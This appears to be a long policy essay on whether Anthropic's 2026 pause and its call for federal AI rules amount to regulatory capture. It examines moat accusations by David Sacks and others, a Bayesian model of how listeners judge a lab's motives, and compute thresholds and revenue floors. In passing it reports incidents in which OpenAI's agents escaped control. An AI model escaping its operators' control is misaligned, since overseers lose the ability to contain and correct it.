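Democrats were more receptive to regulation in general. They will control both houses of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said earlier in November that AI would be a top priority. But no prominent member of either party seems to have endorsed or rejected Amodei's five principles in the first few days. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Parthasarathy was more hopeful, and thought Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction".

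Open-source developers seem to have said little about the November outline in particular. Sacks came closest to speaking for them when he complained about its effect on small custom models. Whatever these developers think of the pause, they have an obvious reason to worry about the proposed power to block releases.

### Why the share price doesn't settle the motive

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and the gain had more than doubled by the close. Even if the pause was a sacrifice, the company's owners ended the day richer on paper. The gain alone does not prove that the pause was good business or that Amodei knew it was.

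The rise is poor evidence for that, partly because one day's trading can't show how much of the gain was due to the pause rather than other news. On the same day, after a weekend of rumours about such a breakthrough, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks and had already swung widely, and Alphabet's shares rose that day too.

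Even if all of it was, investors could have had several reasons to buy:

- They expected a law that would keep out competitors.
- They thought a careful company was less likely to cause a disaster and get sued.
- They were relieved that the delay would cost so little.

Only the first of these involves a moat, and it requires investors to have believed that a law was likely, which Cohen, for one, did not. The last has some support, since the investment firm Wedbush expected no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to a summary that appeared alongside EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

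A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not why its chief executive made a decision. Sincere and cynical decisions can both make or lose money, so a fall in the shares wouldn't have proved Amodei's sincerity either.

### A short sacrifice for a lasting rule

The most serious objection to pairing a pause with a call for binding rules is that the rules could far outlast the pause. Anthropic gives up about six weeks, once, but if Congress responds with a law, it could be in force for decades. A company that wanted protection from competitors might gladly accept those terms.

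The pause is a better bargain for Anthropic the more it raises the chance of getting the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protective law would be worth $20 billion to Anthropic and that the pause made it two percentage points more likely. The expected gain would be $400 million, so the pause would be a bad investment if the delay cost $1 billion and a very good one if it cost $100 million. The less the pause cost, the stronger the objection, so any sign that Anthropic lost little in November supports it.

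Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, before Anthropic had delayed anything. This order makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the demand to profit from the pause. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic paused to support the demand. Amodei more or less says that it did when he describes the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles".

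Defenders of pausing while calling for binding rules reply that the law would bind Anthropic too. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic would also have to accept testing and evaluators that it can currently refuse, and the government could block its next model. A long wait might also set Anthropic back more than most of its rivals, because AI is speeding up its research so much. Over a few years, the law would probably burden the company far more than the pause did.

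This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants the burden to fall only on others. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the law would protect the leading labs, because a rule can burden the leaders and still protect them if it burdens companies trying to catch up even more. Whether that would happen depends on which companies the law covers, and Anthropic's willingness to obey it isn't evidence either way.

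A lab could make the exchange fairer by asking for a law with an expiry date. If the rules lapsed after, say, three years unless Congress renewed them, a short sacrifice would at most secure a fairly short rule, and legislators could check in the meantime whether new competitors had entered the market. The lab could also adopt the 60-day wait before the law required it. That would be risky for a company with a lead of only a few months, but much harder to dismiss as a token gesture than waiting 14 days.

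## Whether the demand or the speaker draws the accusation

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026, before it had announced a pause, and again in November, after it had. Perhaps any lab that asks for binding rules will be accused of this, whether or not it pauses, or perhaps Anthropic will be accused whatever it asks for. If the demand provokes the accusation, a lab can avoid it by leaving the demand out. But if the lab would be accused anyway, leaving the demand out gives up the chance of a law for very little in return.

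The table below compares the same lab with and without a demand, and similar demands from different speakers, to separate the effect of the demand from that of the speaker. "None reported" means that press coverage of the event contained no accusation that the lab wanted protection from competitors, though someone may have made one elsewhere.

| Date | Speaker | Paused? | Asked for | Moat accusation? |
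|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | No | Licences for the most capable models | Yes, from many critics |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | No | Compulsory disclosure | Yes, from Sacks |
| July 2026 | Employees of several labs | No | Government help to pace AI development | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | No | Nothing in public | Yes, over alleged private lobbying |
| Mid-August 2026 | Anthropic | No | Mandatory testing, with power to block models | Yes, from Sacks |
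| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Nothing | None reported |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | No | Embedded evaluators and common limits on progress | Yes, from Sacks and others |
| 12 September 2026 | OpenAI | No new pause | Backed Anthropic's call | Yes, from Sacks |
| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Nothing new | None reported |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic | No | Nothing new; it let evaluators in | None reported |
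| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | A federal law with five parts | Yes, from Sacks |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | No | Shared limits on superintelligence | Yes, as one of several labs |

All eight entries with a public demand drew the accusation, and only one of the four without a demand did. The table exaggerates the support for blaming the demand, because demands that nobody quarrelled over are easy to miss. For example, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for regulation in the same week as Anthropic's November announcement, and VandeHei and Allen report no accusation against him. Several rows also belong to one long argument between the same people, so they aren't really separate cases.

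### OpenAI with and without a demand

OpenAI is the best comparison because it both paused and endorsed a wider slowdown within a few weeks. When it paused in August, it asked for nothing, and critics called the pause marketing. On 12 September, the four biggest labs, including OpenAI, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By the next day, Sacks was warning OpenAI and Anthropic that insisting on their own regulatory framework would show they wanted regulatory capture. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, he called the AI industry a duopoly of the two companies, according to 凤凰网. When OpenAI paused again later that month, the coverage again contained no moat accusation.

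OpenAI had the same owners, products and competitors in September as in August, but it had since joined a call for something that would restrict other companies. This suggests that the demand matters, at least to Sacks.

Another possible explanation is that both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents had escaped, so nobody needed a theory about moats to explain them. Anthropic's November pause followed no such incident, which left more room for speculation about its motives. If the two labs had made identical demands and critics had still accused only Anthropic, the incidents might have been the reason.

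### Sacks and Clark in October 2025

The accusation against Anthropic predates the 2026 pauses. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He described himself as optimistic about how far the technology would go and "deeply afraid" of it, partly because AI systems had begun to contribute code to the tools that would train their successors.

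Clark wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and then work out policies with them. He didn't propose a pause or a licence. The closest he came to a binding rule was urging the public to demand information. If people were anxious about jobs, he said, they should "force us to share economic data". He suggested the same for data on mental health and child safety, and for details about misaligned systems. Any rules that followed would presumably have applied to Anthropic's rivals too, but they wouldn't have stopped anyone from building a model.

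Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark's speech hadn't mentioned state laws. Sacks was using it to criticise what Anthropic had been doing elsewhere.

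In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Amodei said the company would have preferred a national standard but couldn't wait for Congress. He also said that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

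Anthropic had a demand on record in October 2025, but it was mild, and the speech that set off the quarrel barely mentioned it. This suggests that the speaker, rather than the demand, drew the accusation. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks's frustration with the company had been building for months. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, understood the main charge to be that AI safety talk was just a commercial tactic. A critic who believes that can make the accusation in response to any expression of fear, even without a new demand. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

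In 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic even though the law it supported was mainly about transparency, but in September 2026 he welcomed standards for transparency and auditing. He may have objected to states writing the rules, which would make the two positions consistent. He may also have changed his mind after AI agents escaped that summer. Or he may find an idea more acceptable when someone other than Anthropic proposes it.

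### Baker, Sacks and Amodei in August 2026

The next summer, critics accused Anthropic of making a demand it said it had never made. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic didn't sign. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* describes several days of accusations that the company was quietly lobbying Washington to restrict such models. Restrictions would also have hurt Chinese labs that were taking some of its customers. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Keeping quiet hadn't protected the company, because people already had a view of what it was probably seeking in private.

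A few weeks later the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark hubristic and repeated that Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture. Sacks later pointed out that Amodei's own reply hadn't directly addressed Baker's claim.

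Baker then thanked another X user for correcting the story, but said the larger issue was that many serious people believed some version of it. He thought they believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging. This is an example of the speaker affecting the accusation, since the same rumour about a less outspoken chief executive might not have spread as far.

Anthropic was certainly asking for binding rules by then, since it had called in June for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. In his reply to Baker, Amodei described a somewhat softer set of requests:

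- Government testing that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others.
- A limit on the pace of the very best models, with no constraint on companies that were catching up.
- Possibly a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. This was an idea of Demis Hassabis's that Amodei supported.

He also said he was very supportive of the Trump administration's reported plans to test models, including open-weight models as they neared the frontier. This makes August an odd time to accuse him of capturing the government, since he was largely agreeing with a plan it reportedly already had. But his support for testing open-weight models would have worried the people who had just accused him of lobbying against those models.

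Amodei mostly answered the claim about effect. He argued that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors.

Neither quarrel began with a new demand. One started after Clark gave a speech about fear, and the other after Baker repeated a rumour about ambition. But Anthropic was already calling for binding rules both times, as it has been for most of the past year and a half. That makes it very hard to say what would happen if Anthropic asked for nothing, because critics would remember its earlier demands. The closest case in the table is from October 2026, when the company let METR's evaluators in and the press reported no moat accusation, but Anthropic had made its September demands only a month before.

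### Other differences between the cases

Sacks made five of the nine accusations in the table, and it would look quite different without him. He is a venture capitalist, so he may have his own reasons to care about start-ups, and he advises an administration that was already at odds with Anthropic. He has also voiced suspicion when no one was demanding anything. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

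But Karpf, Gold and Trent, who have little in common politically with Sacks or with one another, also criticised the September proposals for favouring Anthropic. In December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the labs' latest warnings and suggested that "perhaps they just want regulation to cement their market position". The comment was about the companies in general, without distinguishing Anthropic, which had paused, from OpenAI, which had not that week.

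OpenAI drew less criticism from Sacks than Anthropic did on 30 November, at least in the coverage. That might be because he objects more to Anthropic. But Amodei also published first that day and listed specific duties for companies, while Altman and Brockman proposed a general principle. It's easier to argue that a rule has fixed costs when its requirements are spelled out.

Anthropic's record also makes the accusation easier to believe. In July Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during the September quarrel, and it paused just after selling them. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued in October that Anthropic needed the leading companies to keep their "effective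 oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating.

Doescher's argument may explain why people suspect Anthropic, but commercial need can't be the only reason. OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's in August, so OpenAI arguably needed protection more, yet the coverage of its pause included no accusation that it was seeking it.

Speakers without a company to protect seem to face a different accusation. In 2023, for example, LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of helping the lobbyists, not of wanting a moat themselves. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington saw the current AI leaders as a growing political liability, so by October 2026 even sympathetic proposals from chief executives may have been a burden in Congress.

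The moat accusation most plausibly depends on both a company with something to protect and a rule it might want, though the rule can be very mild, or only rumoured, if people already distrust the company. On this view, OpenAI could avoid the accusation by leaving out the demand, but it is less clear that Anthropic could.

### How much a pause should change a listener's mind

Whether people make an accusation is a separate question from whether they should believe it. An example can illustrate what a listener should conclude about a lab's motive, though its probabilities are invented and nobody has measured the real ones.

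Suppose there are only two types of lab. A sincere lab acts because it is worried about the danger, while a protection-seeking lab wants rules that will shield it from competitors. Either type can pause, demand binding rules, do both or do neither, but with different probabilities:

| What the lab does | Probability if sincere | Probability if protection-seeking | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
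|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses only | 0.12 | 0.02 | 86% |
| Demands only | 0.45 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Does both | 0.25 | 0.10 | 71% |
| Does neither | 0.18 | 0.28 | 39% |

The last column is for a listener who starts out thinking that the lab is equally likely to be either type. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that the lab is sincere is then the probability that a sincere lab would do what this lab did, divided by the sum of the probabilities that each type would do it. For a pause without demands, that is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.02), or about 86%.

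A pause without demands is strong evidence that a lab is sincere. Such a pause is unlikely even from a sincere lab, but it is six times as likely as from a protection-seeking one, which would lose time and get no law in return. A demand by itself is only weak evidence against sincerity. Both types of lab make demands often, so hearing one lowers the listener's estimate that the lab is sincere only from 50% to 43%.

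Pairing a pause with a demand therefore weakens the pause as evidence but strengthens the demand. If a lab was going to pause anyway, adding a demand lowers belief in it by 15 percentage points, because a protection-seeking lab would then also have a reason to pause. If a lab was going to make the demand anyway, pausing as well raises belief in it by 28 points. Anthropic was in roughly the second position in November, because it had been asking for mandatory testing since June.

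This gain depends on protection-seeking labs being less willing to pair a demand with a pause. Suppose they learn that a short pause makes a demand more persuasive, and start pausing in some cases where they would otherwise only have made the demand. Their probability of doing both rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and their probability of only making a demand falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Both figures now match those of a sincere lab, so the listener stays at 50% with or without the pause, and the pause adds nothing to the demand.

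How much a pause reveals about a lab's motives depends mostly on what the lab gives up by pausing. A lab seeking protection from competitors would pause for a week to get a valuable law but might refuse to pause for a year. Lifland's low estimate of what Anthropic's six-week delay achieved gives a listener some reason to treat sincere and protection-seeking labs alike, while the move of technical staff to safety work, if it lasts, is a reason to distinguish them.

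Listeners also start from different places. With the probabilities in the first table, the results for a friendly, a neutral and a hostile listener are:

| What the lab does | Starts at 80% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses only | 96% | 86% | 40% |
| Demands only | 75% | 43% | 8% |
| Does both | 91% | 71% | 22% |
| Does neither | 72% | 39% | 7% |

The hostile listener more than doubles their belief in the lab's sincerity after a paired pause but still thinks the lab is probably seeking protection. Even a pause without demands isn't enough to persuade them. To bring someone from 10% to even odds, a lab would have to do something that sincere labs do nine times as often as protection-seeking ones. The friendly and hostile listeners are also about as far apart after a paired pause as before it, although both have updated correctly on the same evidence.

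Sacks's reaction in November therefore does not show whether he gave Anthropic any credit for pausing.

Hostile listeners can also err by counting the same evidence repeatedly. A company that has asked for rules once will probably ask again, whatever its motive, so its later demands should count for much less than the first. If a listener who was 50% confident in Anthropic's sincerity treated its demands of October 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 as independent evidence, that confidence would fall to about 30%.

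## Whether the proposed rules would bind small developers

Whatever Anthropic's motives, whether its proposed rules would shield it from competition depends on which developers they cover, how much compliance costs those developers, and whether the rules will cover more of them as AI gets cheaper to train.

### How a rule picks out developers

A compute threshold selects models by the computation used to train them, which is a poor measure of the developer's finances. A start-up that spends most of its investors' money on one large training run could cross the threshold, while a rich company that trains only small models would not.

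A revenue exemption excuses developers that earn less than a set amount, however powerful their models are. In comments on a draft report about California AI policy, LawAI called compute thresholds an excellent first filter but recommended combining them with exemptions and tiered requirements.

A licence binds everyone who wants to do the licensed activity. Anthropic hasn't asked for developers to be licensed. Amodei comes fairly close in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares frontier models to aeroplanes and says the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. Compulsory tests backed by that power might feel much like a licence to a developer above the threshold, but a developer below it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

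The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June uses a compute threshold and a financial floor together, and a developer has to exceed both before any duties apply. Existing laws combine the two tests in other ways:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
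| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | No exemption by revenue |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 FLOP | Above $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to publish some basic information about it, but doesn't need a full safety framework. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can give models below the threshold the same classification.

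The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was in European law about two years before Anthropic proposed it. The EU's law has no exemption for companies with low revenue, so the objection that the threshold covers start-ups applies better to that law than to Anthropic's framework.

Most small companies build products on other companies' large models instead of training their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

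### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The story relied on three people who knew about the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Sacks correctly called the bill "Anthropic-written". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz quotes his statement at length.

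Sacks asked in his post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. The word "eventually" makes this a prediction about companies that will grow or train larger models, not a claim that the bill would cover them immediately. The 24/7 Wall St. summary goes further, describing the draft as broad enough to pull in start-ups far below 10^25 FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold at that level, which by itself excludes everyone below it.

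The financial floor probably matters more than the threshold. If the bill keeps the floor from June, most Silicon Valley companies would fall far below it, and Sacks's prediction would take a very long time to come true. If the bill omits the floor, he has a good point about any start-up that trains a fairly large model. Cimino's description of the draft as a translation suggests that Anthropic meant to keep the floor, but he also said the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, so it may not be there.

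Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc adds that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

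These weaknesses make the draft a poor moat. Charlie Bullock of LawAI feared that auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would be bad for safety, but they would also do little to keep competitors out. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with compliance costs would have had reason to make the audits expensive. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that was protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That motive is also commercial, but the company would be seeking protection from the government rather than from start-ups.

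Hashim's complaint about rigidity further supports Sacks's prediction. The draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass any stronger rules. The June framework recommended that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. If Congress wrote the 10^25 threshold into law without such a review, Sacks's prediction would become more plausible every year.

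### How far the threshold lies below the frontier

On 30 November Sacks returned to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He argued, according to EconoTimes, that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would reach developers of much weaker ones.

Four days later Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Sacks may have relied on such estimates.

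The disclosure narrows the gap a lot. A model that took 10^26 FLOP is 10 times above the proposed threshold, and one that took 3 × 10^25 is only 3 times above it. The largest models could still be much further above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more. Sacks's factor of 100 could therefore be about right for the industry's largest models and still be far too high for most of the Claude models released this year.

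Raising the training compute threshold to exclude small developers is harder because a threshold of either 10^26 or 10^27 operations would also exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it, as several of its own now have. A law can still cover Anthropic if one of its models exceeds the threshold, but a duty that applies separately to each model above the threshold would not apply to the others.

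Kaplan's figures also support Sacks in one respect. If a lab can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a start-up doesn't have to be enormous to compete, but it will probably need more than 10^25 FLOP to do so.

A rough calculation gives the cost of crossing the compute threshold. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million, and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run.

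If the price of computation halves every two years, the $14 million run would cost $7 million in two years and $3.5 million in four. Because the computation threshold is fixed, companies that can't afford to cross it today would be able to later. A revenue floor doesn't have this problem, because cheaper chips don't by themselves raise a start-up's revenue. Anthropic's framework also adjusts its $500 million floor for inflation.

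Better algorithms, by contrast, let a developer get the same capability from less computation. A start-up that only wants to match today's capabilities therefore moves further below the threshold each year, while one that uses the same computation to build a better model stays where it is. The danger is that some models below the 10^25 threshold will eventually be capable of serious harm. The June framework acknowledges this and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. backslashN raises a similar concern about international agreements, since many proposed agreements depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

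An agency reviewing the threshold would have reason to raise it, to spare small companies that can now afford more computation, and reason to lower it, to catch dangerous models that need less. It's hard to say which it would do, so a review alone shouldn't reassure small developers much.

*Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that an early version of the bill also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if their developers expected them to match 2024 models trained with more. This capability test was meant to allow for better algorithms, but its standard would have stayed at the 2024 level while models improved. Quite cheap models would probably meet it by now, so the bill would have reached small developers sooner than a plain compute threshold would.

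### What the fixed costs would do

VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's November complaint that large labs can absorb fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". The June framework would create several such costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. A developer would have to publish a safety framework, certify every year that it had followed it, and issue a risk report every six months. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, test its own security regularly and report serious incidents within 15 days.

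Suppose all this costs $10 million a year, an invented figure. The large lab in the table below has $65 billion in annual revenue, the amount Anthropic was on course to earn, as Kahn reported in August. All four companies in the table train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and the three smaller ones spend less than $1 billion a year on research.

| AI revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Cost under the June framework |
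|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | $10 million |
| $501 million | 2% | $10 million |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

Sacks would clearly be right about the smallest company if the framework had no exemption. With the exemption, the heaviest burden falls on a company that has just passed $500 million, whose share is about 130 times the large lab's. That company may well be the sort of challenger a large lab worries about, though it isn't a small developer. A 2% cost probably wouldn't stop it from growing, but might give it a reason to delay the sale that takes it past $500 million. Congress could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion.

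The true cost could be much higher than $10 million. Anthropic's evaluation venture with Accenture should cost it at least $200 million a year on average, which is 0.3% of $65 billion but 40% of $500 million. The money is meant to build a new field, so it's a poor estimate of what compliance would cost anyone else. But it suggests that a leading lab can afford a standard of testing that a company just over the floor could not, and that a regulator who treated the leader's practice as normal would create a serious barrier.

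Some of the framework's costs would grow with the company. Civil penalties would scale with global revenue, and the required security would depend on how much harm a stolen model could do. But protecting a model against foreign intelligence services is expensive for any company, and a start-up with a very capable model would need nearly as much protection as Anthropic does.

Sacks's point about a single model family is a good objection to any rule that requires a full assessment of every model. A business that uses 50 small models, each for a different task, might have to pay for 50 assessments. The June framework mostly avoids this problem. A developer would write one risk report for the whole company. It would publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, only for a release that was materially more capable than its earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards.

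The framework refers to developers of models "requiring more than" 10^25 training FLOP, which leaves unclear how to count the computation in a custom model. Suppose a business takes a model that somebody else trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and adapts it with another 10^21, which is 50,000 times less. The custom model is above the threshold if the original training counts, but far below it if only the business's own work counts.

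This ambiguity affects only large companies if the financial floor is in place. Without the floor, it could affect thousands of businesses, and Sacks's complaint about small custom models would be largely correct. Stating in the law that inherited computation doesn't count would remove most of the problem.

### Amodei's claim about smaller competitors

In August Amodei defended Anthropic's proposals, saying they would slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors. His evidence, as Kahn summarises it, was that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to cutting-edge models. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for the same reason, saying that start-ups shouldn't bear unnecessary regulatory burdens.

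This is accurate for the June framework, at least for companies below the floor. But escaping the paperwork gives them little advantage, because $10 million hardly matters to a lab with $65 billion in revenue. If the proposals would slow the leaders down, it would be through the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and the government's power to block models. A start-up that didn't have to wait could use that time to catch up.

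Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." But WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital.

WIRED seems right about this, mostly because of the alternative test for research spending. A start-up with only $20 million in revenue would exceed the floor if it spent $1.2 billion a year on research. The $10 million would be half its revenue but less than 1% of its research budget, so it could probably afford to comply. It might also be one of the few companies able to overtake Anthropic.

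Exempting that start-up would be better for competition, but the start-up could build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's. This is the main difficulty with Amodei's claim. A law can exempt small developers who are far behind the frontier with little added risk, but exempting serious challengers would leave out some of the systems the law is meant to control. Whether people will accept less competition in order to regulate those challengers depends on how large they think the danger is.

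A shortage of evaluators could create another barrier. The framework says a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, but it would still require every covered developer to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage. If good evaluators are scarce, the largest labs will probably hire them first, and a start-up that crosses the threshold later might have to wait. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, which might increase the supply.

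Legislators can also remove exemptions before a bill becomes law. SB 1047 originally let a developer avoid most duties by determining that its model couldn't cause massive harm. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes the removal of this exemption as regrettable because it made the bill more costly without improving safety. A lab can sincerely ask for a law that spares small companies and end up supporting one that doesn't. Anthropic could guard against this by saying it would oppose any version without the financial floor.

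Judged by the June framework, the accusation that Anthropic's rules would crush small developers is mostly wrong. Critics are mostly right that the rules would add costs for the next few challengers, though those costs might be bearable. Sacks's broader criticism becomes much stronger if a bill drops the floor or fixes the threshold permanently.

### Open-weight models

Small developers who publish their models' weights would get the same exemption as any other developer. The exemption would help competition by not addressing the risk that people remove the safeguards from small models.

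Above the threshold, a rule can affect open and closed models very differently. Under the June framework, an agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its active safeguards. A closed developer can count its filters and its ability to ban users among those safeguards, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't. A model that would pass as a closed service could therefore fail if its weights were released, much as Howard had warned in 2023.

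In extreme cases the agency could also require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A closed developer could do that quickly, but an open-weight developer couldn't do it. If the law punished open-weight developers for failing to comply, their only safe course would be not to publish the weights.

Legislators also have to decide who is responsible for modified copies of a model. According to *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, the early version of the bill placed all the requirements on the original developer and none on someone who adapted an existing model. This is generous to small developers but hard on the original developer, who would be responsible for changes it couldn't see or prevent.

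Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than any ordinary customisation uses. The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

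None of these exemptions helps a start-up that adapts free models if the large American companies stop publishing such models. The start-up could then pay for a closed model or download a foreign one, which an American law would do little to make safer. Amodei argues that open-weight models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to run them. They do, but a start-up with the weights can rent computers from many suppliers, while one that depends on Claude has to accept Anthropic's terms.

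A law could reduce the harm to open-weight developers by requiring thorough tests before publication and dropping duties that only make sense for a developer who still controls the model. The tests would have to include versions without safeguards, because people will remove the safeguards soon after release. Some models would fail these tests even though they could stay on sale as closed services. Their developers could reasonably complain that the law favoured closed competitors, even if the danger was real.

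## What experiments and polls show about judging a company's motives

Readers can tell from a bill's text which companies it would protect, but they have to guess why a lab asked for it. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such guesses. Most of the relevant experiments concern ordinary companies, solar panels or climate scientists, so applying them to AI labs requires care.

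Many of these studies build on the discounting principle, which the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s. According to this principle, people give a motive less credit for an act when another motive would also explain it. If a safety law would hurt only the lab that asked for it, fear of the technology is the obvious explanation. If the law would also hold back competitors, profit would explain the request too, so people give fear less credit. Kelley called the reverse effect augmentation: people give a motive more credit when someone acts on it despite having something to lose. A lab that pauses before asking for rules is relying on augmentation.

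Discounting a lab's stated worry about danger because it also has a selfish motive is reasonable up to a point. Suppose that half of all labs are worried about the danger, half want protection from competitors, and the two motives are unrelated, so a quarter of labs have both. If labs ask for rules whenever they have either motive, three-quarters will ask, and two-thirds of those will be worried. If a critic then proves that one of the labs that asked wants protection, the chance that it is also worried drops from two-thirds to one-half, the same as before it asked.

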